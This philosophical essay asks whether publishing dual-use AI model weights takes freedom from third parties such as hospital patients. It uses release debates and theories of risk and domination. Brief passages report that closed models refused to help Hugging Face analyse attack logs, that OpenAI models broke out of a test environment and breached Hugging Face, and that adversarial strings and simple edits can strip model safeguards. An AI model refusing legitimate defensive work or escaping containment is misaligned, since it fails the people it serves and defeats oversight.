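# Open release of dual-use AI models and the freedom of third parties

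## Open weights, gatekeeping and whose freedom is at stake

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run it. Companies, universities and hobbyists who could never have trained a large model now build on these releases. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Governments and AI companies have mostly debated open release in terms of security, competition and the rivalry between the United States and China. It also raises a question about freedom, both for the people who download the models and for everyone else.

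Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and publishes it because security teams need such a tool. A stranger downloads it and uses it to break into a regional hospital's network and lock the records. The hospital diverts ambulances and sends a woman home without the operation she was due to have that morning. The laboratory is the releaser and the stranger is the user. The woman is a third party, someone who neither released nor used the model but is affected by what others do with it.

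The case is hypothetical, but its last step has happened in real incidents. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics after a cybersecurity incident. An attack on London blood-testing services in June 2024 disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one patient died unexpectedly during the attack, and that the hospital trust named "a long wait for a blood test result" as one of several contributing factors. These incidents are evidence of how a breached network can harm patients, but not of what part open models play in real attacks.

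Third parties can also benefit. If the hospital's security team had downloaded the same model a week earlier and used it to fix the flaw, the woman would have had her operation. She would have been a third party to that use too, and would probably never have known about it.

### What publication changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Training sets them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights along the way. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

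Developers who release a model's weights often keep back the training data, the code and the training procedure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes open-weight models as ones whose parameters are public but which come without the full training code or dataset. A fully open-source release would include those too. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what went into a model or to rebuild it, but very little to the hospital's patients, because the stranger needs only the weights to run the model and change it. "Open weights" can therefore stand for both kinds of release.

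The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests through a website or programming interface without ever holding the weights. Hosting makes gatekeeping possible, meaning that someone can decide who may use a model and for what, whether through refusals, filters, identity checks or closed accounts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let only trusted defenders use a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Governments can also be gatekeepers. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government used export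 controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models.

Publishing a model's weights ends most of this control. The comparison below draws on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

| Control | Hosted access | Open weights |
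| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | The provider can see requests and look for abuse | Users run the model on their own or rented machines, out of the developer's sight |
| Filtering | The provider can block a request or an answer | A filter works only if the user chooses to keep it |
| Account closure | The provider can cut off a user | There is no account to close |
| Recall | The provider can withdraw or correct the model for everyone | Copies that people have already downloaded go on working |

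Taking a model off a download site helps little, because people who have the weights can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut it down. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users of open weights can remove those refusals and share the altered copy. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, took a different precaution in October 2026. It said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

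In practice, the contrast between open and hosted models is less sharp than a table can show. Users get round the safeguards on hosted models too, often just by wording their prompts cleverly. And anyone who downloads a model with 753 billion parameters needs somewhere to run it. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A data-centre company can cut off a customer, but it has to learn of the abuse first, and it can't see users' requests as the provider of a hosted model can.

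The same privacy also has legitimate uses. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can process patients' records without sending them to an outside company, and NTIA names health care as an industry where this matters. Open weights can therefore benefit patients as well as put them at risk.

The choice is harder because the same abilities in a dual-use model serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. For example, someone has to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system.

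NTIA used a narrower definition, taken from a presidential order. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The size threshold suited a report about national security, but small models, including some image generators, can also do serious harm, and the broader sense of "dual-use" includes them.

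### The freedom of the user

People who defend open release often speak the language of freedom, and much of that language comes from the free-software movement. Its founding body is the GNU Project, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in 1983 to write an operating system that anyone could copy and change. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have, numbered from zero:

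- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires access to the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute their own modified versions.

The GNU Project means "any purpose" literally. Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run a program for any kind of job without having to tell the developer, and "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose". The developer must not be able to revoke the freedoms of someone who has done nothing wrong. A program that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs does not breach freedom 0, because users can remove the code that does this and distribute a version without it.

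Applied to AI models, these rules leave almost no room for gatekeeping. An identity check puts a condition on who may run the model, monitoring makes the user report to the developer, and a built-in refusal is code that the user may delete. (Whether weights alone meet the definition is open to argument. It asks for the form of a program that people prefer to work on when they change it, and for an AI model that could mean the weights, the training data and code, or all of them.)

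The rules come from a worry about power. The GNU Project argues that when users cannot control a program, the program controls them and the developer controls the program, which makes it "an instrument of unjust power". Hosted AI fits that description better than most software did in 1983, since the provider can see each request and change or withdraw the model without asking.

But this freedom is the user's. "Free software means that the software's users have freedom," the GNU Project writes in its statement of philosophy, and the woman whose operation the hospital cancelled is not a user. This omission is harmless for a text editor, but for a program that can break into a hospital network, it leaves out the person with the most to lose. Although the break-in remains a crime, Freedom 0 rules out preventing it by having the developer keep control of the program.

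### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

Developers have been weighing publication against the risk of misuse since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version. It published larger and larger versions over the following months and released the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In this approach, called staged release, a developer widens access step by step so that it can observe the risks at one stage before starting the next. In February 2023 Meta tried to limit the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within two weeks. Meta published the model's successor openly that July.

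In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's NTIA took 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA also saw a weakness in its own advice, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. A release cannot be undone, so a restriction could then come too late.

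The dispute came to a head in the summer of 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and promised to release its weights within ten days, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

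Industry responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatory companies in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that restriction would be worse because it would leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers" and deprive defenders of tools as good as the attackers'.

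Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights and regarded models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that chip makers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models that only it holds. The letter focuses on customers' control over their technology and Amodei's reply mainly on national security, and neither treats the freedom of outsiders as a question in its own right.

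In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it judged so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access under controlled conditions. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Its role as gatekeeper therefore ended permanently with the release. By late September Fasano and colleagues, writing for a competitor, were criticising the release for lacking meaningful safeguards, though they acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model.

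### The question and three answers

Does publishing a dual-use model shrink what third parties can do, by how much, and compared with what alternative?

Whether third parties lose freedom depends partly on what freedom is. The woman who lost her operation was plainly prevented from doing something she could otherwise have done. Her neighbour uses another hospital, which runs the same software but has not been attacked. Theories of freedom differ on whether the neighbour has lost any freedom.

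How much freedom the release takes from the patients depends on what the stranger could have done without it. NTIA insists on counting only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other technology, including closed models. If the stranger could have broken in just as easily with older tools, the release took nothing from the patients, however bad the attack was.

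People discussing open release often don't say what the alternative is. A laboratory could offer only hosted access, delay publication, or weaken the model's dangerous ability before releasing it. It could also withhold the model entirely, but if a rival published something similar a few months later, this would have delayed the risk to third parties only by those months.

Closed access can also harm third parties. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused to help on security grounds, Axios reports, and the company turned to open models it could run itself. Models under their developer's control thus harmed a third party, and gatekeeping hampered its response, while open weights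 helped. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but any comparison of open and closed release has to allow for it.

On one view, the release itself takes freedom from third parties, because the laboratory gave every stranger a power over the hospital's patients, who had no say and cannot escape it. On an opposing view, the stranger who broke in caused the whole loss, because publishing a tool interferes with nobody and the patients were as free as before until someone chose to attack them. Other defenders of open models argue that the greater threat to everyone's freedom, including that of third parties, comes from the few companies and governments that would otherwise decide who may use capable AI. They see open weights as a check on that power.

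## How misuse, and the mere risk of it, can make a person less free

Once the stranger has locked the hospital's records, the woman who was due for surgery that morning cannot have it. Almost any theorist of freedom would call this a loss of freedom, because another person has deliberately put something out of her reach. Theorists disagree about how to describe the loss, and their answers affect which other losses and gains should be compared with it.

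Negative freedom is the range of actions that other people do not prevent a person from taking. Substantive freedom, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, is what she is actually able to do and be, given her resources, safety and circumstances. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 1999) describes development itself as the expansion of "the real freedoms that people enjoy". An earlier lecture, *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), uses the older name "positive freedom" and gives the example of a man who goes hungry because wages are low or he cannot find work. If nobody stopped him from looking for a better job, his negative freedom may be intact, but he is still not free from hunger. Sen argued that even a famine can happen without anyone violating another person's negative rights. Several modern famines struck when food was fairly plentiful, because landless labourers and other groups had lost the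 means to buy it.

A storm that cut off the hospital's power would also have sent the woman home. She would have lost the same substantive freedom but no negative freedom, since no person stopped her. Sen thought the attacker still mattered. People who value substantive freedom can consider it especially bad for one person to deliberately violate another's freedom, and so rank the attack as worse than the storm.

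How much freedom a victim loses also depends on the victim's means. If a richer patient on the same surgical list books a private clinic for the next day, the stranger has interfered with both patients in the same way but has taken much less freedom from the richer one. Sen made a similar point that two people who own identical bicycles are not equally able to get about if one of them is disabled.

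The benefits of open release also depend on which kind of freedom is measured. If an open model lets a rural clinic read scans that it previously had to send away, its patients can do more than before. This increases their substantive freedom but hardly their negative freedom, because nobody had been preventing them from doing those things. If only negative freedom counts, the main benefit of open release is therefore that it helps defenders stop attacks.

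In the version of the negative view that Sen took from the philosopher Robert Nozick, rights are constraints on conduct. Nobody may interfere with anyone else, but nobody has to stop a third person from interfering. Sen thought it inconsistent to value non-interference but not care about defending it. He proposed counting violations among the consequences by which people judge actions and institutions. On that approach, someone who cares only about negative freedom must still ask how many break-ins a release will lead to, even if the laboratory commits none of them.

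A healthy resident of the town who could not have got emergency care that morning was less free for a few hours, even if it made no difference to her day. Economists often treat the loss of an option as harmless if the person would not have chosen it anyway, but Sen called it a non sequitur to infer that her freedom has not changed. How much freedom a person has and how much it contributes to her well-being are separate questions.

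### Options that may not last

The woman's neighbour, whose own hospital runs the same software, still has the access to surgery she had a month ago, but it is less secure. Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* (2007) treats risk and insecurity as a central part of being badly off. It amends Sen's theory to say that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning", where a functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as staying healthy. *Fertile Functionings*, also by Wolff and de-Shalit, distinguishes between wanting to be able to keep up a functioning over time and wanting to be free from the worry that it is constantly at risk.

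Insecurity can make people much worse off before anything happens to them. Wolff and de-Shalit give the example of a person who fears attack on the street and so always takes expensive taxis, or stays at home and misses opportunities. ISRF's *Living in Anticipation* (2022), from a foundation that supports social research, makes the same point about insecure workers and undocumented migrants, who often make unfair sacrifices now to protect their future. Similarly, if the neighbour knew about the flaw, she might switch to a hospital two hours away.

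She worries and makes the longer journey only if she knows about the flaw, but she is insecure whether or not she knows. If she never hears of it and no one ever attacks her hospital, it is much harder to say what she has lost.

### A trap on the path

A pure risk is one that never turns into injury. Some philosophers add that the person at risk never finds out, so that fear and precautions drop out of the picture and only the risk itself remains. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, asked why imposing even this kind of risk should call for justification. The answer runs through autonomy, in the sense that the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the word:

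1. An autonomous person shapes her own life by choosing. She needs the mental abilities to do so, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.
2. An option can belong to that range even if she never takes it, and she can lose it without noticing. There is more to how a life goes than what happens to a person's body or enters her experience.
3. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, whether or not anyone ever steps on it.
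4. Imposing a risk does the same kind of thing. The person can still take the option, but it has stopped being an acceptable one.
5. Imposing a risk can therefore reduce a person's autonomy even if no injury follows.

Oberdiek does not conclude that every risk is wrong, or even that every risk reduces autonomy. A trap in a remote forest does not reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. Similarly, the effect on the neighbour's autonomy depends largely on whether hers is the only hospital within reach and how likely she is to need it.

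The argument depends mostly on the comparison with a trap, which critics have challenged. Sebok, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, objected that talk of risk "limiting" options is metaphorical in two ways. First, a bad result may become more likely while the number of choices stays the same. Second, once the danger has passed, it is hard to see what changed. Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a man eating dinner and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The man never notices, and he finishes his meal with the same options he had when he sat down.

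*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) describes a case that helps to show how much of this Oberdiek can answer. A woman must choose between two doors, A and B, each of which leads to something valuable. Someone has locked door B, but she goes through door A and never finds out. The lock literally removed an option, so anyone who thinks a good range of options matters can say that her range was smaller than she believed. The victim's ignorance therefore does not settle the question against Oberdiek. The diner's case is harder because the chamber was empty, which makes it at least arguable that no option was ever removed.

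Rowe argues from this difference in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, and believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing him. In fact she has loaded a blank by mistake. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it cannot make Adam's bench unsafe in the way that a trap makes a path unsafe. If Adam saw the gun he would be frightened, but his fright would be a harm distinct from the risk.

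Rowe thinks the argument fails even if the chances are real physical ones. Suppose Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with 20 balls, so that it will fire at Adam if number 13 comes out. A perfect predictor who knew all the causes could tell in advance that the gun won't fire. Anyone looking after Adam's interests with that knowledge would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so it is hard to believe that the risk itself made Adam worse off. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reports a related argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. If a toxin in the air will make about 25% of a group of workers ill, each worker either has the traits that make him vulnerable or does not. The 25% describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not something further that has happened to each of them.

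Rowe and Perry are asking whether risk is a harm, but their argument also applies to freedom. If the perfect predictor could see that nobody was going to attack the neighbour's hospital, surgery there was open to her all along. Oberdiek can reply that people have to plan their lives without a perfect predictor, and that an option is safe if it is safe on the evidence a reasonable person would have. Rowe answers that this again places the risk in someone's mind. But Rowe accepts that a theory based on objective risk would give people little guidance, because they can seldom tell what the objective risk is.

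Oberdiek's argument is strongest when the dangerous thing actually exists, as a trap does, and weakest when the danger exists only in somebody's estimate. A published model and an unpatched flaw both actually exist. But whether anyone uses the model to exploit the flaw at the neighbour's hospital depends on what other people decide, and neither the trap nor the lottery machine is a good analogy for that.

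The account also leaves out people who are not making choices. In one of Bowen's cases, someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate. A baby or a person with late-stage Alzheimer's disease has no autonomous choices to lose. Endangering such people clearly matters, and a hospital has many such patients. Oberdiek can accept this only by allowing that lost options are just part of what makes it wrong to expose people to danger.

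A reply printed with Sebok's review raises a different problem, which is that counting the options a threat removes is not enough, since it also matters which ones a person was going to use. In its example, a gun will kill one man only if he stays in his chair, and a contraption will kill another if he moves. By a count of options, the contraption is the greater threat to autonomy, because it removes all but one option while the gun removes only one. Yet if both men mean to stay seated, the man facing the gun is in far more trouble.

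### Doing two things at once

Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, tries to explain the loss without relying on autonomy or on any measure of welfare. Ferretti follows the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter in treating freedom as the range of unimpeded actions open to a person, and is concerned with overall freedom, meaning that range as a whole. As *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) explains, Ferretti judges how free someone is by looking at the options that are compossible, meaning that she can take them together. On this account, imposing a risk shrinks that set, and so interferes with her before any injury. It is wrong when it denies her the measure of overall freedom that people owe one another as moral agents.

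Combinations of options matter to a person's freedom. When a gunman demands "your money or your life," the victim can still keep either one, but he can no longer keep both.

A hypothetical reporter publishes under her own name and keeps her personal life private. A laboratory then releases a model that makes it easy to break into personal accounts. Each article she publishes now carries a 5% chance that someone who dislikes it will break into her accounts and post what they find. She faces no such risk if she publishes nothing.

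A reporter who publishes one article under her own name has a 95% chance of keeping her private life private. If every article carries the same independent risk, her chance after *n* articles is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 60% after ten articles and 8% after fifty. The risk from a single article is small, but she is very unlikely to keep her private life private through a whole career as a named reporter.

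| View of freedom | What she has lost before any attack | What she has lost after an attack | Does it matter whether she knows of the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative, counting only actual prevention | Nothing, since nobody has stopped her from doing either | Her privacy | No |
| Substantive, with Wolff and de-Shalit's concern for security | The security of having both | Her privacy, and whatever she could do only because of it | Partly: knowing adds worry and the cost of precautions |
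| Oberdiek's | The option of publishing safely | Her privacy as well | No |
| Ferretti's | Part of her chance of doing both, and more of it the more she means to write | The combination altogether | No |

If the writer retires after fifty articles with her privacy intact, Sebok could say that she did everything she wanted and lost nothing. Ferretti and Oberdiek could use Sen's distinction to reply that she got what she chose but had fewer safe choices at the time. That seems right about the years when she was writing, but it leaves open how much such a loss matters once it is over.

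Knowing about the risk makes more practical difference than the last column suggests. A reporter who knows the odds can decide which half of the combination to give up, and may stop writing about certain people. (Whether real people restrict themselves in this way is an empirical question.) A reporter who doesn't know will go on publishing and run a risk she never agreed to. She is spared the worry but loses the chance to protect herself. On Ferretti's view, both reporters have lost the same combination, and telling the second about the risk would not restore it.

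Bowen raises a puzzle about adding up such losses. Two people face the same electric shock, one with a 50% chance of receiving it and the other with a 25% chance. If the shock is a harm of 100 and risk is itself a harm in proportion to its size, then when both people receive the shock their total harms are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Some philosophers suggest that the shock absorbs the earlier harm of the risk, which would bring both totals to 100. But then the shock adds only 50 to the first person's harm and 75 to the second's, which is no more plausible.

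The same puzzle arises in the reporter's case. If the risk from one article had already taken 5% of her privacy, the person who broke into her accounts would take only the other 95%. Had the risk been 90%, the intruder would have taken only 10%. That is a strange way to divide the blame between the laboratory and the intruder. Ferretti's defenders would do better not to add the two figures, because they describe how free the reporter was at two different times.

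### Domination

Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) focus on power instead of options. In their sense of the word, a person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. Their standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Even if the master never interferes, the man is unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

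Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this idea to risk, starting from two news stories. In December 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". In March 2020 janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that contractors had sent them, without warning, to clean rooms that people with Covid-19 had used; Amazon had kept its technical and financial staff fully informed. A Ms Carrion, who had had a similar experience at Citigroup, asked, "So who guarantees my safety?"

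Neither O'Polka nor Carrion came to physical harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that both had a complaint all the same, because someone else was deciding what they could safely do. Three features make a risk imposition dominating in their sense:

- **Power.** The person who imposes the risk can change what others are safely able to do. Usually the power runs one way, but two drunk drivers can dominate each other.
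- **Dependency.** The person at risk cannot get away without paying a high price. A swimmer who dislikes a coach's methods can find another coach, whereas Carrion would have had to give up her job.
- **Arbitrariness.** The people subject to the power do not control it. Maheshwari and Nyholm follow the philosopher Philip Pettit here: those who hold such power can use it when they please and need not fear any serious penalty.

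Domination is worse when it covers more of a person's options, or more important ones, and milder when she has reliable safeguards. In Arizona the safeguards were weak. Companies had moved their tests there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

Rowe's perfect predictor does little to weaken this account. Even if a predictor knew for certain that the kind master would never interfere, the enslaved man would still live at the master's discretion. His freedom depends on whether he would keep his options if the master changed his mind. Sebok's diner has a complaint for the same reason, since he finished his dinner only because another person let him and the cylinder happened to turn in his favor. The reporter can also count as dominated before any attack occurs, even if she doesn't know about the danger.

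A critic could object that Carrion's real problem was her employer's power over her, which the infected rooms only revealed. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a dangerous order can deepen existing domination or extend it to a new part of life, such as a worker's health. This reply helps in workplaces but is less useful when the people have no earlier relationship, as with a hospital patient and a stranger who has downloaded a model, because the risk then has to create the domination by itself.

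### Laboratories and strangers

Much of the account fits a laboratory that decides alone to publish a dual-use model. The hospital's patients have no vote on the release and no practical way to escape its effects. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that people can dominate others through negligence, so the laboratory need not wish the patients ill. They also define imposing a risk broadly, as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. That definition would cover publication, unless the stranger's later decision to attack relieves the laboratory of responsibility, which is a separate dispute.

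The fit is worse after the release. The kind master can change his mind every morning, and Google could have recalled its cars at any time, but a laboratory cannot recall weights it has published. It has no more power over the patients through that model than anyone else who holds a copy, so they would gain nothing by flattering or petitioning it.

So the laboratory exercises an unchecked power once, and in doing so gives it up. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that a single act can dominate, and mention a terrorist who endangers a group only once. What the laboratory keeps is the power to decide about its next model, and a laboratory that has never published anything has that power too. (One that offers only hosted access also keeps a continuing power over its users, which defenders of open models count as domination in its own right.)

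The strangers with copies of the model are the ones who still have power over the patients. Whether they dominate anyone is less clear. Each can choose when to attack, and the patients have no control over that choice. But the strangers do not act together, most have never heard of the hospital, and the break-in is still a crime. Maheshwari and Nyholm mean their account to cover risks that arise from the "disparate actions of many individuals", but for simplicity they develop their argument in terms of individuals.

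The nearest case they discuss is the gunman, who has no history with the passer-by. He dominates the passer-by for as long as he holds the gun on him, because the passer-by cannot leave or argue without risking his life. A stranger who has broken into the hospital's network and is demanding a ransom is in much the same position as the gunman. Someone who has merely downloaded the model is more like a person who owns a gun in another town. If having the means to do harm were enough to dominate someone, every patient would be dominated by thousands of people who wish them no harm.

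Two of the conditions, impunity and the capacity to interfere, help to narrow this down. A knife attacker has a fair chance of being arrested, while an intruder working from another country may have very little, so the same criminal law can check the knife attacker's power much better. A stranger has the capacity to interfere with the hospital only until its security team fixes the flaw, after which the downloaded model gives him no power over these patients through that flaw. Pettit calls resources and protections of this kind "anti-power". The patients are not protected by being able to download the model too, because the ability to attack the stranger's hospital would not keep their own open.

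Maheshwari and Nyholm say that some risks are too slight or too brief to amount to domination and only leave people vulnerable to it later. A patient whose hospital has an unfixed flaw that many unknown people could now exploit seems better described as vulnerable in this way than as dominated. The patient still has a complaint about freedom, though a weaker one than the enslaved man has against his master.

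### If every activity takes freedom

All these accounts face the objection that they count too many ordinary acts as reducing freedom. Driving to work puts pedestrians at some risk of death, and a game of frisbee puts other people in the park at some risk of a bruise. Burri (2022) observes in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* that people often expose innocent others to a risk of serious harm for trivial benefits. If each of these acts reduces somebody's freedom, saying that open release does so too is a weak criticism of it.

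Oberdiek's example of the trap in the remote forest provides part of an answer, since some risks are too distant from a person's life to affect her autonomy. Other risks do reduce it but may still be justified. Similarly, Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the element of domination in playing frisbee or driving counts against these activities, but that the benefits usually outweigh it. They do not think the benefits outweighed it for O'Polka or Carrion, even though O'Polka might one day gain from safer cars and Carrion was earning her wages.

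Ferretti's approach allows a more direct reply, because a ban also removes options. Forbidding people to drive would make pedestrians safer but leave nearly everyone, pedestrians included, with far fewer options. Steigleder builds a theory on this conflict. A right against all risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action, so Steigleder divides risks into two classes. People must be free to impose risks of the first class, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. Nobody may impose risks of the second class without sufficient reason, because general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being.

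Driving with ordinary care belongs in the first class and driving drunk in the second. The debate over dual-use models is in effect about which class publishing them belongs in. Maheshwari and Nyholm cite a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that applies to both classes: nobody may expose a person to a risk unless she benefits from the wider social practice of risk-taking to which it belongs. Traffic usually passes this test for pedestrians, since they also ride in ambulances and buy food delivered by lorry. Open models could pass it for the neighbour if they made her hospital safer or her treatment better by enough to outweigh the danger.

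All of these tests require at least a rough idea of how large the danger is. The reporter's 5% was invented. No one has a comparable figure for the neighbour, and it is not obvious what one would measure, because her estimated risk depends on whether she is grouped with all hospital patients, with patients of hospitals that run the same software, or with patients of hospitals that have been slow to install the fix. Burri, who has doubts about theories that rely entirely on the size of the risk one agent imposes on one person, looks for a way to judge such acts without that number.

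## The case that open release takes freedom from third parties

Nobody can put an exact figure on the neighbour's danger, but the argument against the laboratory doesn't depend on one. It runs as follows:

1. The model gives many people a serious power to harm others.
2. Publishing the weights removes the means of withholding that power from the few who would abuse it.
3. Some of those few will foreseeably use it.
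4. Their victims lose options, or live under threat.
5. The victims had no say in the release.
6. The laboratory could have done otherwise.
7. So by publishing the model, the laboratory takes freedom from third parties.

The claims about models come from writers on AI policy, who mostly discuss harm and security. The argument that this harm also takes away freedom relies on the philosophers' accounts of lost options and domination.

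Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave an early and detailed version of the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They expected some upcoming models to pose extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose such risks, and they accepted that open-source software had brought large net benefits.

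A cancelled operation is far below that level too. The argument about freedom can apply to smaller harms, because the woman loses her operation whatever happens to the rest of society. But the benefits of a release could more easily justify a smaller harm.

Seger and colleagues had reasons to think that many people would hold this power. They estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, whereas anyone could run the finished model on rented hardware for about $4 an hour. An attacker may not need to run it for long, since one critical flaw can be enough to disrupt a vital service. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, running and altering the very largest models takes enough expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The claim that many people could misuse an open model therefore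 fits mid-sized models better.

Developers can lose control of an open model very easily. A user could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Publishing a model's weights can even weaken the controls on other companies' hosted models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey forbidden requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

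Somebody will almost certainly misuse a published model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already altered many open models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. A laboratory can foresee this misuse without knowing who will commit it or whom it will harm.

As alternatives to open release, Seger and colleagues suggested giving trusted auditors a private copy, offering researchers special access, releasing in stages, and paying people who find safety problems. They admitted that these methods have shortcomings. None of them gives every hospital a model it can run on its own machines.

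### A decision nobody can reverse

An open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. This matters morally because a laboratory needs to know more about a model before releasing it openly than before hosting it. If someone discovers in March that a hosted model can break into hospital computer systems, the provider can start blocking those requests. A laboratory that openly released the same model in January needed to know about that ability beforehand, but developers have often found out what their models can do only after releasing them.

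The two possible mistakes are also unequal, because a laboratory can later publish a safe model it withheld but cannot take back a dangerous one it published. Seger and colleagues expected some risky models to become safe to publish as society's defences improved. The chance to publish later is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but not a conclusive one, because delay can also do permanent damage. If the hospital would have used the model to fix its network, releasing it later does not undo the harm to a patient who lost her operation during the delay. The laboratory also keeps its choice open only as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights.

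A laboratory can publish a corrected version of an open model, but it can't make anyone switch. People usually want ordinary software updates because they offer protection. A safety update to a model often removes something the model could do, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version, including an artist whose image generator would stop producing nudes.

### How far Amodei goes

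Dario Amodei made a more cautious claim in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models" because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them.

Amodei called this a secondary concern. His main concern was that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considered it "irrelevant" to this concern whether the models were open, and the most dangerous might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry. In that case, third parties would lose much of their freedom without any open release.

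US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei, who regarded harmless open models as a public good and did not want them banned, objected that this would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei did not claim that open models are more dangerous, and thought testing should settle both that question and whether biology favours attackers.

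A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, criticised Amodei for leaving open models out of an earlier essay of nearly 20,000 words. The post argued that most of the defences in that essay assume bad actors cannot get the weights. Yet the post's author considers open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open AI today.

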